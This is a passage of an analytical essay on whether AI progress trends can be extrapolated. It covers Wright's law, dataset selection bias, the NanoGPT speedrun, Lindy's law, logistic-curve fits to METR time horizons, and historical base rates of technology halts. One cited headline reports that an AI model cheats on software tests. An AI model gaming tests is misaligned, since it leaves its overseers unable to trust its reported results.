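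Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and that the total has been doubling every three years, so costs fall by about 7% a year. If annual production then levels off, the next doubling takes a little over four years, the following one almost nine, and the third 17. Under Wright's law, costs would fall more and more slowly but stop falling only when production ends, whereas under Moore's law they would keep falling by 7% a year.

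A long, smooth trend can depend on something else that has also been growing smoothly, and you can't see this from the trend alone. For instance, researchers kept Moore's law going by putting rapidly increasing effort into computer hardware. The track record of extrapolation comes mostly from periods when inputs like this were growing.

### Technologies missing from the data

These datasets may favour technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, among them crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This made sense for a study of technologies that improve, but they judged improvement over the whole record, including the years being forecast. Someone forecasting from the middle of the record couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. The filter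 would also remove a technology that improved for a while and then stalled for long enough, which is the kind of case that would count against expecting long trends to continue. It is unclear how much this matters, because some of the 13, such as crude oil, may never have had an improving trend.

Nagy and colleagues had already narrowed the data when they collected it. They took whatever cost data they could find, but required at least ten consecutive years of both costs and production. Few people compile such figures for a product that failed early. Annual production also rarely fell much in the dataset, so it includes few technologies in decline.

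The mix of technologies is also odd. Chemicals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53, and the chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they can't show whether progress slowed after the 1973 oil crisis. Long series also produce far more forecasts than short ones. The longest, for the price of American milk, covers 79 years and accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts in the main test, or about a fifth.

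Farmer and Lafond checked some of these problems. Giving every technology equal weight didn't change the results much, and neither did removing half of the technologies at random. They also point out that the data contain several clear breaks in trend, so the measured errors already include the effects of such breaks. These checks address the worry about milk well, but they can't correct for technologies that never entered the database.

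In these data, the forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few technologies have records long enough to test this.

None of the 53 series measures what an AI system can do. The nearest equivalent in AI is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is a kind of cost. Time horizons and Epoch Capabilities Index scores measure capability instead, and nobody has tested this method on a large collection of measures like these. The track record is good evidence that extrapolation beats guesswork a few years ahead when a technology is still growing. It is much weaker evidence about how often technologies halt, because the researchers set out to measure forecast errors, not to count halts.

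### Many small improvements

The second argument is that trends might be smooth if progress comes from many sources that succeed or fail independently, because the good and bad luck mostly cancels out.

Suppose a field has 20 independent lines of research, each with a 50% chance in any year of making the field's products 10% better. On average, ten succeed, and together they make the products 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as good. In about three years out of four, between 8 and 12 succeed, making the products 2.1 to 3.1 times as good. The chance that all 20 fail in the same year is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A field with only one such line would make no progress in about half of all years.

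A favourite example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the program that Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2024 needed the equivalent of 45 minutes, and by January 2025 contestants had cut the time to three minutes.

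That 15-fold speed-up came from 21 innovations, which changed almost every part of the system, from the model's design and the training method to the precision of the arithmetic and the software. If all 21 had contributed equally, each would have made training about 14% faster, and losing any one of them would have left a speed-up of about 13-fold.

The contest has continued since then. In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, which together cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The average record was less than 5% faster than the one before. METR used an AI system to help classify the ideas by originality, and found that shallow and moderate ones together produced a 21-fold gain. A typical shallow idea was to switch to a newer version of a software library. The remaining gain, about 1.5-fold, came from deeper ideas such as Muon, a new training method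 that developers have since used in much larger models.

The contest supports the claim that progress can come from many modest steps, but the rate of progress wasn't steady. In the eight months to January 2025, the time halved about every two months. It then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. From January 2025 to March 2026, including that plateau, the time halved only once, which is roughly six times slower than before. Many sources of improvement protect a trend against bad luck, but they don't help if they all become harder to exploit at the same time.

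Early records came quickly partly because the contestants were catching up with the rest of the field. METR found that most of the first 20 records used techniques that other researchers had already published. Later records relied more on new ideas, which take longer to find. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach therefore spreads the gains over the seven years since GPT-2, and calculates that the computation needed to train such a model fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. He expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, though possibly only after several more tenfold gains.

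METR also warns that the public record shows only the ideas that set records, not how many others the contestants tried. Successes could keep coming at a steady rate while each one takes more failed attempts. Some of these ideas may also work only on small models.

### One large innovation and a growing budget

Whether frontier AI also advances through many small steps is a separate question. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If hundreds of small ideas produced that gain, progress should be hard to stop. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find those ideas and mostly didn't find them.

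Researchers trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much extra compute each model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Independent savings would have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because their savings overlapped.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time, with transformers, the type behind today's language models. This gain grew with the scale of training. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended this pattern to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers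 contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings.

This suggests a different reason for the smooth trend. Developers adopted one very good idea, which became more valuable as they raised their compute budgets by about the same factor every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that efficiency will keep improving only if developers keep investing in compute.

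The estimate that Suleyman cites equates efficiency gains alone with a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year. But at the small, fixed scale of the NanoGPT contest, Gundlach finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year. If Gundlach is right, AI progress can rely less on efficiency gains than the higher estimate suggests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference into a pair of formulas. The usual assumption is that capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T:

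C = A · T

An extreme version of what Gundlach and colleagues found would be

C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose that A and T both stand at 100, and that researchers then improve A tenfold while compute stays fixed. In the first formula, C rises from 10,000 to 100,000. In the second it stays at 10,000 until developers have enough compute to use the better algorithms.

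There are reasons to accept this only in part. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the models of 2023, so the 88% figure also depends on extrapolation. The reconstruction explains a 3,360-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold, and if that estimate is right, many small improvements could explain the rest. The transformer also combined several ideas, and one of the most important, a mechanism called attention, was already about three years old. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large compute budgets because they expected to have them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

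Independence also matters for a popular version of the argument. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* lists several trends that have each lasted for years, including growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency and the length of tasks that AI can do. It argues that several of them would have to stop to prevent explosive growth. That would be very unlikely if the trends were independent. If each had a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that three would stop together would be one in a thousand. But if they all depend on the same growing investment, and that investment has a 10% chance of ending, the chance that they all stop together is close to 10%, however many trends are on the list.

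The post also claims that progress would still be explosive if it slowed fivefold. It says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, which would mean an increase of about 145,000-fold in ten years. At a fifth of that rate, the increase would be 11-fold. Progress would continue, but few people would call going from one-hour tasks to 11-hour tasks in a decade explosive.

### Lindy's law and Gott's rule

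Lindy's law requires no knowledge of how a technology works. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, introduces it with the example of two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers should still expect the second to erupt sooner, because it would be a strange coincidence to arrive within an hour of the other's first eruption in 100,000 years.

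The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III turned this intuition into a formula in *Nature* in 1993. Suppose that a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. Gott assumes that people observe it at a random point in its life, so the fraction of its life already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within t more years if L is less than T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

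P = 1 − T/(T + t)

Counting the AI trend from 2019 gives T = 7. With t = 2, P is 1 − 7/9, so Alexander estimates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

Gott usually states his rule as a range. There is a 2.5% chance that something will end before it has lasted another 1/39 of its present age, and a 2.5% chance that it will last more than another 39 times its present age. For our species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, this gives a 95% chance of extinction between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years from now. That range is so wide that we learn little from the rule.

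If t equals T, P is one half, so the median remaining lifetime of a trend that began seven years ago is seven more years. Alexander's post uses both "on average" and "median" for this figure, but under Gott's formula the mean is infinite. The chance of lasting at least t more years is T/(T + t), and the mean remaining lifetime is the area under that curve, which falls so slowly that the area grows without limit. For example, the trend has a 1% chance of continuing for more than 99 times its present age and a 0.1% chance of continuing for more than 999 times its present age.

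The wording matters in practice because another form of Lindy's law uses the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, defines the law as an expected remaining lifetime proportional to age. If the expected remaining lifetime equals the age T, the chance of surviving t more years becomes (T/(T + t))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, instead of 22%, and a median remaining lifetime of 2.9 years. Alexander assumed the distribution that gives 22%, and says he doesn't know what it means for AI.

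### The choice of start date

The formula has only one input from the real world, the age of the trend, and people can choose when to start counting.

| Start date | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, the start of the current run | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2010, the start of Suleyman's data | 16 years | 11% | 2042 |
| 1956, the founding of AI as a field | 70 years | 3% | 2096 |
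| The control of fire | about 1 million years | 0.0002% | about a million years from now |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 100,000, even though what we know about chips, algorithms and money is the same in both. The argument from fire sounds so much stronger than the argument from 2019 almost entirely because of the million years.

Alexander counts a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. This rules out fire as a starting date, because growth has sped up several times since then. Someone could still treat all technology as a single million-year trend, but then the tiny probability would apply to the end of all technological progress, not to a stall in AI. Starting in 1956 has a similar problem, because AI research went through quiet periods and changed its main methods more than once.

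The rule doesn't settle cases where people disagree about when a trend began. Someone who thinks the newest training methods changed the trend in 2024 would set T at 2 and get a 50% chance of another change within two years. Someone who sees the same methods as the latest step in a longer trend would get a much lower figure. People have to decide what counts as the same trend before they can use the formula, and that requires the kind of knowledge Lindy's law was supposed to replace.

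### When age is a bad guide

The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the reasoning behind Gott's rule. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he argues that being at no special moment in history doesn't justify predictions about a particular thing whose age is already known. One of his examples is Gott himself, who was 46.3 years old on 27 May 1993. The rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139, which is implausible given what we know about how long people live. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Caves argues that most things have time scales of this kind, and that a forecast should include them.

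He also points out that Gott's rule assumes a risk of about 1/T that something T years old will end in the next year. For a seven-year-old trend, that risk is about 14%, and it falls as the trend gets older. Lindy's law is a good guide only if the risk does fall with age. It could also stay constant or rise.

The risk of a trend ending could stay constant as the trend ages, just as a radioactive atom is no more or less likely to decay because it is old. If, for example, the main threat to AI progress were a war over Taiwan with a 5% chance of starting in any year, the chance of a halt within two years would be about 10%, whether the trend was seven years old or 70.

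A trend's age can still be informative in this case, because people rarely know what the constant risk is. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible yearly risk as equally plausible, each year the trend survives makes the high values less likely. After T years, the chance of surviving another t is T/(T + t), the same as in Gott's formula. This is a better justification for Lindy's law than the idea of a random observer, but it works only if the risk has stayed the same throughout. A million years without a halt is very little evidence about a risk that appeared when AI began to depend on a few chip factories.

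The other possibility is that the risk rises with age, as it does for people. *Supercentenarian paradox* (2022) discusses the Gompertz distribution, which actuaries often use for adult lifespans and in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age. In cases like this, the reverse of Lindy's law holds, and a long life so far is a reason to expect the end sooner.

A trend that uses up something finite belongs in this group. If a country's spending on AI has reached 1% of its economy and doubles every year, it can't double seven more times, because it would then exceed the whole economy. This is true whether the doubling began three years ago or 30. Each year of growth brings the limit closer, so the trend's long success is part of the reason it must end soon.

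AI progress probably involves all three kinds of risk. A hidden flaw in the methods should seem less likely the longer they keep working, the risk of a war or a ban has little to do with the trend's age, and limits on money and electricity get closer with growth. Alexander would accept much of this. He says that anyone who understands the process should model it instead of relying on Lindy's law. He has a good point against critics who feel sure, without a model, that growth will level off soon, but that doesn't make 22% a measured probability.

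### From a line on a graph to an ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argue that even a perfect forecast of a trend might not answer the question people care about. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they think nobody knows what a given height on the line means in practice.

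Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can plot perplexity and extend the line, but they can't work out from a future model's expected perplexity how well it will play chess. They have to train the model and test it. Yudkowsky and Soares say researchers also can't work out at what perplexity AI would become able to kill everyone, so the two don't use such graphs to predict when AI will reach that point.

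Measures such as METR's time horizon partly meet this objection, because hours of skilled work mean more to most people than perplexity does. But even with an accurate forecast of the time horizon, forecasters wouldn't know when AI systems will be able to run a company or make an important scientific discovery. They would also need to know how the time horizon relates to those abilities, and a longer record of the time horizon doesn't give them better evidence of that.

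The objection also applies to people who expect little from AI. A slowdown in a measured trend wouldn't prove that a particular ability was far away, because that ability might need only a small further gain.

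## S-curves and the difficulty of dating the bend

The most common objection to extending AI trends is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true, because anything that keeps doubling eventually uses up something it depends on. In Astral Codex Ten's example of an epidemic, cases grow exponentially until most people have caught the disease, then level off because almost nobody is left to infect.

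The objection proves that growth will end, but not that it will end soon. If a measure of AI ability levels off after one more doubling, people who expect little from AI will have been right. If it levels off after 20 more doublings, it will have risen about a million-fold, and people who were worried about the rise will take little comfort from its end.

Forecasters can estimate when an epidemic will slow because they often know roughly how many people can catch the disease, and that number is the ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI, so people often try to infer the date of the bend from the shape of the curve so far, which is very hard.

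### The logistic formula

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the quantity Q approaches a ceiling K:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/K), which has the solution Q(t) = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Here Q₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate when Q is tiny compared with K. At that stage the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. When Q reaches K/2, the percentage growth rate has halved and the absolute gain per year is largest. This is the inflection point, after which Q can at most double.

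The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and double every year at first. Two of them have ceilings, of 100 and 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 99.7 | 970 | 32,768 |

After three years, the lowest value is only about 7% below the highest, a gap that few measures of technology are accurate enough to detect. After ten years, the highest value is 11 times the lowest.

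The curve with the ceiling of 100 reaches its inflection point after 6.6 years, and the curve with the ceiling of 1,000 reaches it after 10 years. Each doubling of the ceiling delays the inflection by one doubling time. So if a forecaster knows the ceiling only to within a factor of 1,000, the possible dates for the inflection span ten doubling times.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data doesn't solve the problem, because a small measurement error can greatly change the estimated ceiling, or even determine whether there appears to be one. Suppose a quantity measures 1 at the start, 4 after two years and 16 after four. That is exact yearly doubling, and the best fit has no ceiling. If the last reading is instead 15.5, about 3% lower, the logistic curve through the three points has a ceiling of 280. If it is 15, the ceiling is 136, and if it is 14, the ceiling is 64. A reading above 16 would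 imply growth faster than exponential.

Noise can also hide a bend that has already happened. At the inflection point, the old exponential trend is only twice as high as the S-curve. It is three times as high after one more doubling time and five times as high after two. The upper end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.2 times the central estimate. With measurements that imprecise, a forecaster couldn't use a single model to rule out the old trend until about 1.7 doubling times after the inflection, even if they knew the old trend exactly.

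### An inflection dated to June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani tried to date the bend in AI progress by fitting a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They note that METR also fitted S-curves in its original study and found inflection points far in the future. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted a version of their paper under the title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

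An inflection in June 2025 implies a low ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the first half of 2025, at around 110 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, could finish tasks that take people three hours. If the fitted curve passed between these two readings in June, its ceiling was between four and six hours.

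Ge, Bastani and Bastani also built a more detailed model, which treats AI ability as the product of two components. Base ability comes from making AI models larger, training them on more text and teaching them to follow instructions. Reasoning ability comes from newer training methods that teach an AI model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Of the three growth shapes the researchers tried for these components, an S-curve gave by far the smallest error. In that fit, the inflection for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the inflection for reasoning ability falls on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already slowing in 2025, but gains from the new reasoning methods hid the slowdown.

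They support the model with a theorem about products of S-curves. Take k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time and α is the gap between one inflection and the next. Long before its inflection, each curve grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, so the product of k curves at first grows by a factor of e^k. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth factor is divided by e. With three curves, the product grows 20-fold per unit of time at first, then 7.4-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then it stops growing.

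This shows how a product of several S-curves can look exponential at first and then slow down in stages. But the theorem fixes the number of curves in advance, and all of them are already growing at the start. A new method discovered partway through would add another factor, and growth could speed up again. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs. They conclude that the main question is whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and that curve-fitting can't answer it.

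### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

METR and the Wharton team of Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed so much partly because they measured a curve's error differently. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, which measures how many doublings the curve is off by. The Wharton team fitted its single logistic curve by minimising squared errors in the time horizon itself.

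In a made-up example, three models released at equal intervals have time horizons of 4, 30 and 240 minutes. One candidate curve for these points is almost exactly exponential, and the other is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 13 hours.

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4 | 30 | 240 | | |
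| Exponential | 4 | 35 | 300 | 3,625 | 0.15 |
| S-curve | 12 | 60 | 240 | 964 | 3.5 |

The S-curve is three times too high for the first model and twice too high for the second, but these errors are only 8 and 30 minutes. The exponential is only 25% too high for the third model, but that error is an hour. The S-curve therefore fits better if errors are measured in minutes, and the exponential fits better if they are measured in doublings. The choice matters because the forecast for the next model is about 9 hours with the S-curve and 43 hours with the exponential.

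Measuring the fit's errors in minutes makes it depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest time horizons and are the hardest to measure. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is closer to a fixed percentage than to a fixed number of minutes, which is a good reason to prefer logarithms. But a logarithmic fit gives a model from 2019 as much weight as one from this year, so a real change in the trend can take a while to show up.

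Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede that comparing their curve with METR's is not fair, because the two fits minimise different quantities. They also concede that their models have more parameters than METR's and were tested only on the data used to fit them. Such a test favours models with more parameters. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit the same data worse than the best exponential by the same measure of error.

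Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four different curves, one of which levels off, fitted METR's data about equally well. Even the curves that keep rising gave very different forecasts for when AI systems will be able to do tasks that would take a person 125 years. Plain exponential growth gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, while a curve that speeds up gave July 2028 to March 2032. This supports the more modest claim that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, and undermines the claim that the inflection had already passed.

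A better test is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which curve predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this with four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests, and found acceleration in three.

### What METR measured next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month as the paper. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, at least twice the ceiling that the single logistic curve implied. Alexander gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model released was so far from the curve.

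People who expected no bend also underestimated progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend and guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warns against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that interval is just within the range of ceilings that the logistic curve allows, so Opus 4.6 was strong evidence against the curve but didn't quite refute it. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*).

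Alexander's criticism applies less well to the two-component model. Its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and only then flatten, so a high result in February was no evidence against it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't fit very well with their claim in the title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, and they still say in the ICML abstract that the inflection has passed.

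The evidence since July doesn't show the predicted flattening on tasks with clear right answers. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study of Anthropic's internal data that METR published earlier that month. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this.

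AI models appear to do worse on work that a computer can't easily check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. The gap alone doesn't show that either measure has passed an inflection point, although Naam also argues that the internal figure is growing more slowly.

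### How the vertical axis changes the bend

Whether a curve bends can depend on the scale of its vertical axis. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis compares a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises in a fairly straight line, with a chart of time horizons, which curves upwards. He argues that they are essentially the same picture. A logistic curve, for example, has an inflection point at half its ceiling on an ordinary axis but none on a logarithmic axis, because its percentage growth falls from the start. If the axis shows log(Q/(K − Q)), where Q is the quantity and K is its ceiling, the curve becomes a straight line.

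A complete halt is much harder to create or remove by changing the scale. If this year's models can do nothing that last year's couldn't, every scale that ranks them by ability will show a flat line. So readers can understand a claim that progress has stopped without knowing the scale, but a claim that it has passed an inflection point means little until someone names the scale.

METR's scale could produce a false bend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. A modest gain in ability can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another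 tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain. If AI ability had improved at a constant rate, time horizons would have grown very quickly between two and 30 minutes, and their growth would then have appeared to slow.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, so most of that tenfold gain was on the easy stretch. The gains since then have been on the harder stretch, and the time horizon has kept rising at least as fast. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their result makes an inflection in ability in 2025 look less likely, because the curve should have bent that year even if ability was improving steadily, and it did not.

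### Solar power and birth rates

The other two entries in Alexander's hall of fame are official forecasts that put the bend too early many times in a row. One is the solar power forecast in the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes every year. Alexander cites a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions' forecasts with what happened. In each edition, the forecast started from the latest figure and had new installations levelling off or even dipping, but each time they kept growing.

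The agency has a partial defence because it describes its scenarios as showing where particular policies would lead, not as forecasts. If governments kept adding support for solar power after each edition came out, a scenario based on existing policies would have been too low even with a perfect model. But many readers used the scenarios as forecasts, and after several errors in the same direction the agency had good reason to expect another.

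The United Nations made a similar error with birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling, its projections repeatedly showed the decline slowing soon, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. Alexander thinks the rate may have flattened in South Korea last year, while the rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. Knowing that a birth rate can't fall below zero did not help the UN date the bend, because the decline can stop at any level above zero.

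Both organisations modelled the process behind the trend, as Alexander recommends. The International Energy Agency models energy markets in detail, and the UN has long studied how birth rates change as countries develop. But their models still depended on the doubtful assumption that a recent, rapid change would soon slow.

Alexander chose these examples to illustrate one kind of mistake, and he doesn't count how often people correctly predicted a bend. Critics of von Foerster's population formula expected growth to slow, and it did. Extrapolating Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have given a poor forecast for the following decade. The solar and fertility cases show that experts can keep predicting a bend too early for years, but not how common this is.

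### One S-curve after another

Many people who expect AI progress to continue apply Kurzweil's argument about technology in general to AI methods. They argue that each method has a ceiling, but a new one takes over when the old one reaches it. On this view, the field's progress is a chain of S-curves, and it can stay close to exponential for much longer than any one of them.

The chain only works if each new method arrives in time. The quantity in the earlier table has a ceiling of 100. A new method with a ceiling of 10,000 that also starts at 1 and doubles every year at first would initially be worse than the old one.

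If the new method is invented in year 3, it overtakes the old one in the middle of year 9. The best available result still improves more slowly before then, rising from 56 in year 7 to 88 at the crossover, but its growth soon speeds up again. If the new method is invented in year 10, the best result stays between 91 and 100 for more than six years.

In year 3, the old method has reached only 7.5% of its ceiling, and its growth still looks exponential. To keep growth smooth, researchers have to start on a replacement before the trend shows that they will need one. They might do so because they understand the old method's limits or because some of them dislike it.

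Reasoning models look like a replacement that came in time, if the dates that Ge, Bastani and Bastani estimate are right. In the case of the airspeed record, jets replaced propellers, but nobody developed a successor to the last generation of engines, and the record has stood ever since.

Nothing guarantees that AI will follow the first pattern. Even if progress does come as a chain of S-curves, that doesn't tell us how long the flat stretches between them will last. Supporters of extrapolation reply that the timing is not pure luck, because when a method starts to disappoint, the people who fund it and work on it look for something else. They add that people who check each known source of progress for limits will always overlook the undiscovered ones, and so will expect too many bottlenecks. This warning is sensible, but it applies to every field where people want progress, including those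 where progress stalled.

### How long the next breakthrough might take

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* tries to estimate how long the wait will be. It is addressed to people who think that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known sceptics, think AGI will need something different. LeCun thinks AGI may still come from deep learning, the broader family of methods that includes LLMs, and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

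Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to current models:

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | Transformers and LLMs |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human feedback |
| 2024 | Models that reason step by step |

Alexander then applies Lindy's law. Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine years. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so the median wait for an advance on that scale is 16 years. Under Gott's formula, the chance of such an advance reaches 25% after a third of the present age, which is three years for the smaller advance and a little over five for the larger. He points out that many people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI to take about that long anyway. Even if sceptics are right that LLMs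 aren't enough, they therefore can't be confident that AGI is decades away.

He considers the objection that later breakthroughs should be harder to find, and replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the intervals between advances about the same. But in his own list, the gaps after 1967 shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. This is probably partly due to the bias towards recent events that also affects Kurzweil's milestone plots. The list leaves out the training method backpropagation, which became popular after 1986, and the LSTM network of 1997. Adding them would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19, 11 and 13 years. The intervals would still shrink, but it is a matter of judgement whether that is because progress is speeding up or because smaller advances count as landmarks when they are recent.

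Alexander also argues that a stall in LLM progress would be short. AI companies already know of many alternative methods, but have no reason to bet on them while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try the alternatives, after which progress would resume where it left off.

This is much more optimistic than the Lindy estimate in the same post. For a present age of nine years, Gott's formula gives only a 5% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within six months. The two claims are compatible if the next important method already exists and only needs funding. In that case the Lindy estimate measures the wrong thing, because it dates advances already recognised as important. But Alexander doesn't say which of the existing proposals could be that method.

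His best point is that a new method could now catch up faster. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and he says companies spent most of that time building up to larger models. They now have the data centres, so a new method could begin at full scale. In the example of the two methods, the second wouldn't have to start at 1. If it could start near 100, the plateau would last only until someone invented it.

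That depends on the new method working well on the chips and data that companies already have, and on the companies recognising its value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the scale of training. A method with a similar pattern could look unremarkable in small trials, and a company would have to risk a very expensive training run to find out how good it was. Testing several candidates might take more than a few months.

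A two-year delay would be hard to see on a chart of AI since the 1950s. But time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and two years at that rate would have brought a 64-fold increase.

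## How often technologies have stopped improving, and why

AI's own record is too short and noisy to date the change in its rate of progress, but forecasters can also use a base rate, which is how often progress in other technologies has stopped. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of trends chosen without regard to how they ended, a rule for what counts as a halt, and the number of years they observed each trend.

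The measured rate of halts depends on which technologies are included. Famous failures would make halts look common, while successful technologies would make them look rare. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved. The rate also depends on how long researchers watched each trend. Ten halts among 100 trends could mean a 10% risk per year if they watched each trend for one year, or about 0.1% per year if they watched each for a century.

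If H is the number of halts and Y is the total number of years in which the trends were still growing, the yearly rate λ and the chance of a halt within t years are

λ = H/Y and P = 1 − e^(−λt)

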